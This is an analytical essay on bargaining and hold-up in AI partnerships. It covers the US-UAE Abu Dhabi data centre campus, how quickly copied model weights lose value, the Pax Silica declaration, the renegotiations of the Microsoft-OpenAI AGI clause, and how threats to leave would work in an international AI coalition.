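The economist Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes how a foreign investor's bargaining position weakens after it has built something. A country that wants a copper mine offers a mining company low taxes because the company could go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't take the mine away, so the government raises the taxes. Vernon called this form of hold-up the obsolescing bargain.

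The pattern is weaker when the host keeps needing something the investor hasn't handed over. For example, a host that seizes a factory may be left with outdated technology. In 1987, Stephen Kobrin tested whether the pattern held for manufacturing in developing countries and found that, unlike in mining, foreign companies' bargaining power did not inevitably decline.

An AI data centre has something in common with both. The building resembles a mine, but the chips in it age quickly, and the host needs new ones from abroad. Suppose a foreign owner delivers a batch of chips each year. Each batch produces 100 in its first year and then a third less each year than the year before, for a total of 300 over its life. Under the agreement, the host gets half of this. If it seizes the chips, it keeps everything they produce from then on, but receives no more deliveries.

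| Batches delivered | Value left in the chips | Host's gain from seizing them | Future batches that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 1 |
| 2 | 500 | 250 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 633 | 317 | 2.1 |
| Many | 900 | 450 | 3 |

The host's temptation to seize the chips grows as they accumulate, as Vernon's argument implies, but it levels off because older chips lose value. Ignoring any preference for early returns, a host that expects more than three further batches would never gain by seizing the chips. It would gain even less if it couldn't run them without the owner's software, spare parts or models. The danger is greatest when the host expects deliveries to stop anyway, for example because a new government in the supplying country has promised to end them.

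### The Abu Dhabi campus

The campus that the UAE and the United States are building near Abu Dhabi is a good place to look for an obsolescing bargain. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a short official summary of the May 2025 agreement, provides for a 1 GW data centre within a planned 5 GW cluster. It promises "robust US security standards" and a joint working group within 30 days, but doesn't mention what happens if either side leaves. The working group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

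Other terms come from news reports:

- The UAE could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Tom's Hardware.
- For every dollar it invests in new data centres in the region, it must invest as much in the United States, as Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* reports.
- It agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report.

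The first phase, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

This differs from Vernon's mine because the host is also a large investor. The UAE is also paying for power stations, including a $6.1 billion solar and battery project and a $980 million gas plant. How specific these are to the campus depends on its size. Running constantly, 1 GW uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, about 5% of what the UAE consumed in 2025, so the grid could probably absorb the power if the first phase failed. The full 5 GW would use about 25%, and that much power would be much harder to sell to anyone else.

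The order of events also favoured the United States, because the UAE made its promises first and the chips came in stages. A US official quoted in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) said that the first licences came only after the UAE had made concrete plans for matching investment. Those licences covered chips that American companies would operate, and none for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, has urged the department to publish these requirements. If only the United States can interpret them, it holds a residual control right over every later shipment.

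In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls, moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries, so more exports can go there without a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that, for advanced chips, the new rule works through a list of approved companies. The buyer and every end user must be on the list, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The list is part of an American regulation, which the US government can change without asking the UAE.

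An obsolescing bargain would produce a shift like this one, with the host getting better terms as the building nears completion. But the UAE had also supported the United States during that year's war with Iran, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites its defence partnership and its support for American security interests. Nothing published shows the UAE threatening to obstruct the campus unless the rules were eased. If the UAE demanded a smaller matching investment once the chips were running, that would be stronger evidence for Vernon's theory.

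The UAE has instead publicly given up some of its alternatives. Its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said of American technology, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." In Urpelainen's model, a state that hopes for investment has a reason to claim that it is locked in, so the remark proves little. The agreement to cut ties with China is more convincing, because it would take time and money to reverse. G42 is also testing a system that lets American partners see in real time who is using the chips. This would make it hard to divert the chips secretly, but it can't stop a government from seizing them openly.

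The war also showed that a fixed site is vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported in September that the Emirati authorities would probably split the planned campus into a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground, though G42 said that work on the campus was going as planned. Each extra site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, so splitting up the campus would add to the money that the UAE can't recover.

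The test is incomplete because the phases after the first are still only planned. So far the foreign side has kept its leverage by delivering the chips in stages, as Kobrin's findings would suggest.

### How fast a copied model loses value

A partner that leaves with the weights has an advantage over outsiders only until they can get an equally good model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that these open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best models overall. Its November 2024 study had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark.

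Individual models also hold the lead for less time than they used to. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, competitors took about a year to catch up. In 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and each was ahead on at least some tests.

If outsiders catch up after three months and a departing partner needs one month to get its copy running, it has two months of advantage, which is probably not worth breaking up a partnership for. If outsiders need 24 months to catch up, the same copy would give it 23 months of advantage.

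The averages come from a period when several companies were close together and sold access to their best models. Competitors could study those models and sometimes train their own on the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. A coalition with a large lead might keep its best model private, which would prevent such copying, and might also control most of the chips a rival needs to catch up. If its models speed up AI research, a partner that left with a stolen copy could also use it to help build the next one. But a large lead would give rivals more reason to spend heavily and to steal, so it might not last as long as the coalition expects. Data from 2025 can't settle these questions, because nobody had a lead that large.

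A copy of a model also keeps its abilities after better models appear. One that can find flaws in the software of power stations remains dangerous for as long as the operators leave those flaws unfixed. A copy may therefore lose its commercial value long before it stops being a security risk.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that want secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. It began in December 2025 and had 24 members by June 2026, according to The National (2026). The EU joined that month, when the Commission signed on its behalf (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

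Pax Silica's founding declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, consists almost entirely of intentions. The members "encourage efforts to partner" on technologies that include advanced AI models and chips, "will endeavor to provide access" to the technology for trusted partners, and intend to cooperate on investment security. The text contains no budget, voting rule or provision for leaving.

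EU governments checked the terms of the declaration they were signing. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that it is "not legally binding" and leaves the EU's own export controls untouched. The declaration doesn't guarantee that Europe can buy advanced chips without export restrictions, but the Commission planned to ask the United States to confirm this. Seven member states had expressed reservations in March, and the Commission reportedly told them that the United States had ruled out any financial obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27*.

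The San Francisco Declaration went slightly further. It defines the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect, calls protecting them "a shared endeavor", and plans working groups, five of which the United States has proposed. It also has no terms on leaving. Only ten governments signed it, not including the Netherlands and Taiwan, where the leading lithography and chip companies are based. A member can evidently stay in Pax Silica without joining every new step.

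Marco Perugini argues in Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) that members will come to lose more by leaving. They may pay into a proposed $250 million fund for critical minerals and send people to a training programme developed with Stanford University. Governments outside the group may also look like less reliable partners when suppliers allocate chips. The effect on chip supply could matter a great deal, but the fund is small. Divided equally among 24 members, it comes to about $10 million each, and the total is less than 1% of the cost of Stargate UAE. A government would be unlikely to stay in a group it disliked to protect an investment of that size.

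Pax Silica's members have pooled no chips, data centres or models, so it isn't a coalition in the sense used here. Each government still controls its own bottlenecks in chip supply, although some commentators quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, have called the group a "club" whose insiders could control those bottlenecks. The Netherlands could stop licensing exports of lithography machines without leaving the group, and that would hurt the other members far more than if it merely resigned.

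## What does the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI show about hold-up?

Unlike the members of Pax Silica, Microsoft and OpenAI have shared chips and models since 2019. They have renegotiated several times, most recently in April 2026. The two companies publish their main terms, and Microsoft's filings show how much money passes between them. The evidence for what they threatened in private is weaker because it comes from press reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources.

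### Computing in exchange for models

In July 2019 OpenAI was a small research laboratory, founded as a nonprofit, that needed more computing than it could afford. Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and work with it on AI supercomputers for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. To cover its costs, OpenAI (2019) planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

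Microsoft later raised its commitment to $13 billion. It had paid $11.6 billion of this by September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

Microsoft's data centres are less specific to OpenAI than their cost might suggest, because other customers can use the same chips and computing is scarce. In Williamson's terms, they are dedicated assets. Microsoft warns in its *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, that capacity may stand idle if customers move their AI work elsewhere. Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software had cost $216 billion by June 2026, up from $133 billion a year earlier, though OpenAI uses only part of them.

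The licence was more specific to the partnership. Microsoft built products such as its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, and those products would have lost much of their value if Microsoft had lost access to the models before it had a good substitute. OpenAI could have moved its models to another cloud with some engineering work, but the contract didn't allow it to.

### A trigger that only OpenAI could pull

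OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is presumably why it offered Microsoft only technology that came before AGI. Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived. According to Fortune (2025), people saw this as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. (heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* describes the clause as a right for Microsoft to terminate, but this doesn't fit Fortune's account.)

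In 2019 OpenAI described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one person. According to Fortune, it has also publicly defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human. The companies have never published their contract's definition of AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement referred to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

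This is a textbook incomplete contract, because a court would struggle to apply any of these tests. Experts could disagree in good faith about whether a model had mastered chemistry or merely learned to pass chemistry exams. Profit is easier to check after it has been earned, but the reported test is whether a system is able to earn it. When the wording didn't settle a question, OpenAI decided it, so in practice OpenAI held the residual control right.

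A made-up example shows how much such a right could be worth. Suppose that Microsoft's remaining rights are worth $40 billion, and OpenAI threatens to end them by declaring AGI early. If Microsoft thinks it has a 75% chance of getting a court to overturn the declaration, it expects to lose $10 billion, so it would pay at most that much to prevent the declaration, leaving aside legal costs. If no court would hear the case, it would pay up to $40 billion.

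Even a good chance of winning in court might not protect Microsoft very well, because a lawsuit can take years and a model can lose its lead in months. Microsoft would be in much the same position as the newspaper publisher when the owner of the press illegally threatens to remove it.

The clause also weakened Microsoft's incentive to invest. Better supercomputers would make OpenAI's models more valuable, but would also end Microsoft's rights sooner. As the models improved, Microsoft had more to lose and an early declaration became easier to defend.

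### The talks of 2025

OpenAI's need for computing outgrew what Microsoft could supply, which strained the relationship, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. At the same time, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use other suppliers only after offering the work to Microsoft.

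OpenAI then wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns and passed any further profit to the nonprofit. The 2019 bargain hadn't settled this change, which required Microsoft's consent. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year.

Each side had something to threaten:

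- OpenAI could declare AGI. Windows Central mentions claims that it planned to do so by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that its executives had also discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour.
- Microsoft could withhold its consent. The Financial Times reported that month that it was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran until 2030.

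Microsoft could fall back on its existing contract, which kept giving it access to the models during the talks, while OpenAI had a deadline. Bargaining theory therefore predicts that Microsoft would get favorable terms.

Microsoft (2025) announced the result of almost a year of difficult talks on 28 October. Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models developed after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

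OpenAI got its restructuring, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies and release certain models openly. Within a week it had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft held about 27% of the restructured company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. It would have held 32.5% without dilution from the recent funding rounds.

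So Microsoft did well on the terms that mattered most for protecting its licence. If the panel could reliably reject a false declaration, the threat in the earlier example would not work. The companies had agreed that the panel would decide, but the announcement named neither its members nor the test they would apply.

Part of the licence stayed tied to AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last only until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. These rights are hard to withdraw in practice once people have learned the methods, which may be why OpenAI insisted on a separate limit.

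### Amazon and the agreement of April 2026

The new terms lasted six months. Under them, Azure remained the only cloud to offer the models through an API, which lets other companies' software call them directly. According to heise online, OpenAI saw this restriction as an obstacle to selling to businesses, because many of them use other clouds.

In February 2026 OpenAI made a larger deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in it. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company. On 27 February Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged. The statement is quoted in a history of the AGI clause by Willison (2026), a software developer.

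Two months later they changed the terms again. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud, and that Microsoft's licence would continue until 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20%, though neither company has confirmed it.

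| | 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI buys $250 billion more from Azure but can use other suppliers freely | Azure remains the primary cloud |
| Sale of OpenAI's products | Microsoft is the preferred partner | API access only on Azure, some other products anywhere | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Some "pre-AGI" technology | Models and products until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Models and products until 2032, not exclusive |
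| OpenAI's revenue share | Not announced | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap |
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to the panel | No longer affects revenue payments |

Willison and Directions on Microsoft both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. It clearly no longer applies to the revenue payments, but the April announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so the panel may still have a role there.

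Microsoft's alternatives had improved by this time. On its earnings call for the March quarter, it said it was using its in-house MAI models to generate images in Bing and PowerPoint. In June, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described the revised agreement as freeing Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI. Microsoft had also invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in its July results (Microsoft, 2026). Its Maia 200 chips ran both OpenAI's models and its own, according to its earnings call that month, so they would still have been useful if OpenAI had left.

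These alternatives haven't yet replaced OpenAI as a source of revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s AI Sales Mostly Come From OpenAI, Disclosures Show* estimates that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, though less than 10% of its total revenue. The estimate assumes that AI sales kept growing at the rate Microsoft reported for March. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the company's filing that the payments rose to $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of total revenue.

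### How much of this was hold-up?

The theory explains what happened to the AGI clause best. Microsoft had made investments that depended on a licence, and OpenAI could threaten that licence by applying a vague term. Microsoft used the next negotiation to remove the danger, first by bringing in a panel and then by making the payments independent of AGI. Nothing in OpenAI's growth or its dealings with regulators obviously required either change.

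Like General Motors' promise to buy car bodies from Fisher, OpenAI's $250 billion commitment protects a supplier that has to build capacity in advance. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take more than six years to spend that much, even if none of the money were revenue share. The commitment also exposes Microsoft to the risk that OpenAI can't pay. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion three months earlier, according to Ámbito.

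Microsoft's power over the restructuring was closer to a veto, because OpenAI couldn't go ahead without its consent. Microsoft didn't need to exploit the money that OpenAI had sunk into Azure. The outcome resembles Slapin's cases, in which a state gets concessions by obstructing something the others want. Microsoft's best threat was to stay in the existing contract, so its power also had little to do with leaving.

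Some of the changes in ownership were due to regulators. OpenAI had wanted to convert fully into a for-profit company. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after pressure from regulators and critics, and left the nonprofit in control, according to Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025). The nonprofit would probably have kept control even if Microsoft had made no demands.

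The end of exclusive hosting is harder to interpret. OpenAI would have wanted other suppliers if Microsoft had been overcharging a captive customer, but also if Microsoft had been fair and short of chips. Microsoft says in its annual report that it is managing "infrastructure capacity constraints". OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also kept rising after it was free to buy elsewhere, which suggests that it was adding suppliers more than escaping from one. The $250 billion commitment may account for part of the increase, though, so the payments don't prove that the old terms were fair.

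The agreement of April 2026 may not have required a threat from either side. Suppose that selling through every cloud would raise OpenAI's value by 100 and cost Azure 40. A partner with no shares in OpenAI would lose the full 40 and demand at least that much in return. If Microsoft owned a quarter of OpenAI, its shares would gain 25, leaving a net loss of 15, so a fairly small concession would satisfy it. That concession could have been an end to Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI. Dropping a restriction that had come to cost more than it was worth would then have been ordinary renegotiation.

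The Decoder concluded that Microsoft would from then on profit mainly as a shareholder. This may be right, but it can't be confirmed from the filings, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the $10 billion a quarter is revenue share and how much pays for computing that costs Microsoft money to provide. The revenue share used to be small. TechCrunch, working from leaked documents, put it at $866 million for the first nine months of 2025, after deducting what Microsoft paid OpenAI. If that figure is right, Microsoft had much more to lose from the AGI clause through the licence than through these payments.

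The case gives little evidence on underinvestment, the main harm the theory predicts. Microsoft may have built less for OpenAI than it would have if its rights had been secure. But it also had reason to fear building too much for a customer that might run out of money, and that fear would have led to the same caution.

### What governments would lack

When two American companies threaten each other, both know that a court may eventually settle the dispute. Microsoft didn't sue over the Amazon deal, but it could have, and both sides had to bargain with that in mind. If a court ordered OpenAI to keep supplying its models, OpenAI could hardly refuse and go on doing business in the United States. Governments also take legal advice into account, as Britain did in ELDO, but a government that lost such a case could still withhold the models and accept the diplomatic damage. In the earlier example,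 a partner with no enforceable claim would have to treat the whole $40 billion as at risk.

Shares would also be hard to reproduce in a partnership between states. They let Microsoft benefit when OpenAI did well with other suppliers, so Microsoft had less to lose by letting OpenAI partly leave the partnership. Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion of net gains on its OpenAI investments in the year to June 2026, mostly from the restructuring that diluted its stake. It could also sell its shares and end its involvement without taking anything out of the project. Governments can't own shares in each other. They could own shares in a joint company, but some would probably not let a partner sell its shares to an outsider, because of who the buyer might be.

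Besides providing courts, a common legal system let officials in the United States press OpenAI to change its restructuring, and both companies had to accept the result. Sovereign states have no comparable authority above them. American securities law also requires Microsoft to publish audited accounts, in which it disclosed its full revenue from OpenAI for the first time in July 2026. Bloomberg used that figure to estimate how much of Microsoft's AI business depended on OpenAI. Governments negotiating over a joint project don't have to publish such accounts, so each can keep understating how much it needs the others.

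## How would threats to leave work in a coalition that holds an AI lead?

No group of states has held an AI lead together, so any account of how threats to leave would work in such a coalition must be inferred from bargaining theory, older joint projects and plans that nobody has carried out. The plans cover votes and contributions in some detail but contain very little about members that want to leave.

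### What published proposals provide

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive plan. One international facility would have a monopoly on advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other large training runs. The facility's scientists would sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar work elsewhere after they left.

*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes a European laboratory that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. CFG wants governments to commit most of the initial funding in advance. That would remove a paying member's easiest threat, which is to withhold next year's instalment. CFG also suggests a legal form under EU treaty law, which would give the project, at least for its EU members, courts that most joint projects lack.

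The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. It includes a draft treaty. Forethought calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" and presents the plan as a rough draft. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry.

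| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state | At first EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Nine founders, then any state or large company that buys shares |
| Votes | Not specified | Partly by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | By shareholding, with 52% for the United States and a two-thirds majority for major decisions |
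| Withdrawal | No clause | Membership rules cover suspension and expulsion, but not voluntary exit | No clause |
| Outsiders | Export controls on AI chips | Openly released models and some research programmes | Restricted model access and a share of profits if they train no frontier models, otherwise no AI trade |

If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a member leave only with everyone's consent, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). A member can also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, as Britain might have done over Concorde, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change. That argument would be harder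 to make in a project whose purpose is to stay ahead of outsiders.

None of the three plans sets out what a former member may keep using. Under Forethought's rules, a former member that trained no frontier models could presumably claim the benefits of an outsider "in good standing", including cheap but restricted access to the project's models. It would lose its votes and its right to buy frontier chips. A former member that trained its own frontier models would be cut out of all AI-related trade. A member would therefore lose much less by leaving if it did not go on to compete, although the remaining members would vote on whether it was in good standing.

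CFG would let members expel a state for "deliberate obstruction" of the project's mission. This rule could apply to a government that blocks decisions to get better terms, but also to one that sincerely objects to releasing a dangerous model.

### How Intelsat's dominant member gave up votes

Intelsat built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats it as a precedent because the United States could have built the network alone but chose to work with partners. In 1964 the United States signed interim terms with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The terms gave it about 60% of the votes, guaranteed its share would never fall below 50.5%, and made an American company, Comsat, the system's manager.

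The allies had some protection because fourteen kinds of important decision needed votes worth 12.5% in addition to the American ones. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't stop it if those three sided with the United States.

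European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they settled for a promise of new negotiations. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later, and the United States tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible.

The permanent terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, ended Comsat's management by 1979 and created a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems.

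A better European alternative doesn't explain much of this change. Europe still had no working launcher when the parties agreed on the text in 1971, and the Franco-German satellite Symphonie went up on an American rocket in 1974. The promise of 1964 probably did more, because it obliged the United States to reopen the terms and let every party help settle them. By then the United States also had what it wanted most, a network that reached every continent and used its preferred type of satellite.

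In Intelsat, therefore, the dominant member, the United States, kept a promise to give up power after the project had succeeded. But it still needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and to reserve radio frequencies for satellites. It also wanted their goodwill in the Cold War. The holder of an AI lead might not need anything comparable from its partners.

### Before the partners invest

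At the start, a partner's main threat is to stay out. According to Forethought, if the United States tried to build AGI alone, chip-supplying countries could threaten to withhold lithography machines, supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American projects or close their markets to American AI.

*Digital swing states*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that a bloc of middle powers (states that matter in AI but lag far behind the United States and China) could threaten to switch to open-weight models or European-designed chips, and that the superpowers would then have to offer better terms.

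The threat to switch to cheap alternatives has a weakness that depends on how far they lag behind the best AI systems, a gap that Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) call the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. When the gap is small, a bloc would lose little by switching, but access to the best systems is then not worth a large concession. When the gap is large, the bloc would lose a great deal by switching, and the United States knows it. Under the outside-option principle, an alternative worth less than the bloc's present share does not improve the bloc's terms.

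Control of a scarce input is a better basis for a threat, because withholding the input hurts the United States most when the stakes are high. Winter-Levy and colleagues similarly conclude that leverage from supply chain bottlenecks is valuable in almost every future, and they expect it to be most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

Middle powers could also improve their alternatives by working together. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU and countries such as Japan, India and South Korea pool the costs of developing frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match either superpower, but that together they can preserve some choice.

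But a bloc can lose members too. In the Intelsat talks, the Europeans negotiated as a bloc to strengthen their position, and the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The United States could try to split an AI bloc by offering one member early access to its best models.

### While the project needs their inputs

Once the work is under way, a partner's leverage depends on how much it can disrupt and how quickly. Forethought's plan puts half of the computing in the United States and half in other founding countries. Suppose the project is 12 months from its goal, computing is its only bottleneck, and the eight other founders host equal shares of the non-US half. If one of them shuts down its data centres, the project loses about 6% of its computing and finishes less than a month late. If all eight do so, the remaining work takes 24 months. One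 host alone can therefore demand little, but the eight have a strong reason to organise.

A country that supplies lithography machines can do more damage, but more slowly. Replacing ASML would take over a decade, but withholding new machines would not affect the chips a project has already installed. A Dutch threat to withhold them would therefore matter a great deal to a project with five years to go, but very little to one with six months left. Forethought similarly argues that the United States will depend less on its allies once it owns enough chips to develop AGI.

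Nobody knows in advance how far they are from the goal. A supplier that thinks the goal is near has to make its demands soon, even if its partners think there is plenty of time and see the demands as opportunistic.

### After the lead is won

Partners that expect to become dispensable have reason to doubt promises of later rewards. Suppose A will run the finished systems, worth 100, and promises B 40 of this in return for inputs that cost B 25. Once the systems work, A would lose only 10 if B left, and it would lose another 5 through damage to its reputation if it broke its promise. A would then pay at most 15 to avoid both losses, so B can't count on recovering its 25.

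B would lose at least 10 by contributing on these terms, so it should refuse unless it gets at least 10 in advance. A would still keep 75 after paying 10 now and 15 later. Promising B more than 15 later wouldn't help, because B would still expect to receive only 15.

This gives partners a reason to press their demands early, while A still needs them. It fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding about states that are losing relative power. Intelsat's European members, by contrast, expected to grow stronger, so they could wait.

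The problem may be less serious if a lead needs constant upkeep. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, a country could soon fall behind if it stopped getting new chips, so it would still need its suppliers. The suppliers lose their leverage only if the lead is large enough to sustain itself, for example because the leader's AI systems speed up AI research so much that nobody else can catch up.

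An episode in June 2026 shows how quickly partners can lose access. According to Winter-Levy and colleagues, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restrictions. The episode shows that a company can't guarantee foreign access against its own government's wishes. It doesn't show what would happen to a promise in a treaty, because the partner countries had only a company's promise.

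Forethought proposes technical safeguards against the United States taking over the project once AGI exists. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, and divide them among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

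These safeguards would help B in the example. If B's consent were still worth 40 to A after the lead was won, A would have a reason to keep its promise. But a computer normally has to decrypt weights to run the model, and half of the computers would be on American soil. A switch that any member could use alone would also let any one member hold up the project indefinitely. Requiring several members to act together would reduce this danger but leave a single ally with less protection. In its Intelsat study, Forethought listed enforcement against a member with a decisive advantage as an unsolved problem.

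### When the leaver joins a rival

A partner that leaves to join a rival does more harm than one that just leaves. In the earlier three-member example, the project was worth 120 with B and 30 without B, so the others would pay B up to 90 to stay. If B joining a rival would leave them another 20 worse off, they would pay up to 110.

The extra harm also gives the others a reason to use force or economic pressure. Suppose they could block B's move with export controls and sanctions that cost them 10. If B were only going home, they would gain nothing by imposing these measures, so B could ignore a threat to impose them. If B were joining a rival, spending 10 would save them 20, so B should take the threat seriously.

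The table treats the other two members as one side and splits the joint surplus equally. It assumes that the rival offers B 50.

| If B leaves | The others get | B gets | Most the others would pay | B's share if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B goes home | 30 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| B joins the rival | 10 | 50 | 110 | 80 |
| B tries to join the rival and the others block it | 20 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The rival's offer raises B's share from 45 to 80, but the others' ability to block the move lowers it to 50. If they would lose 25 by blocking, more than the harm they would prevent, B could expect 80.

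The others may also exclude a member before it does anything wrong. In the same example, A and B can make 90 without C and 120 with it. If they pay C its share of 15, they gain 15 from its membership. Suppose C might do its part and then pass the model weights to a rival, and that A and B would lose 100 if it did. They would be better off without C if they thought the chance of this was above 15%. They could instead keep C as a member but let it use the model only through their servers.

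The published plans rely more on pressure and exclusion than on concessions. MAGIC's members would put export controls on signatories that broke the rules, and the facility would vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries. CFG lists unauthorised technology transfer as a ground for expulsion. Coercion works best against members that depend heavily on the project, such as countries without frontier models of their own. It is riskier against the Netherlands, which could retaliate by withholding lithography machines.

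Exclusion can also create the rivals it is meant to prevent. Responding to the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States unreliable, any reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own frontier system, whatever the cost. In a coalition, members that watched the others punish B might start preparing alternatives too.

### Access, votes and pace

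Members of such a coalition might care less about money than about access to the models, votes and the pace of development.

Giving another government access to the coalition's AI mostly takes extra computing. But whoever runs the servers can cut off that access overnight, so it doesn't solve the commitment problem. Giving a partner a copy of the weights does solve it, but also makes it easier for the partner to leave for a rival and more harmful if it does. The coalition would therefore be most reluctant to share the weights, even though partners could rely on them more than on access through servers.

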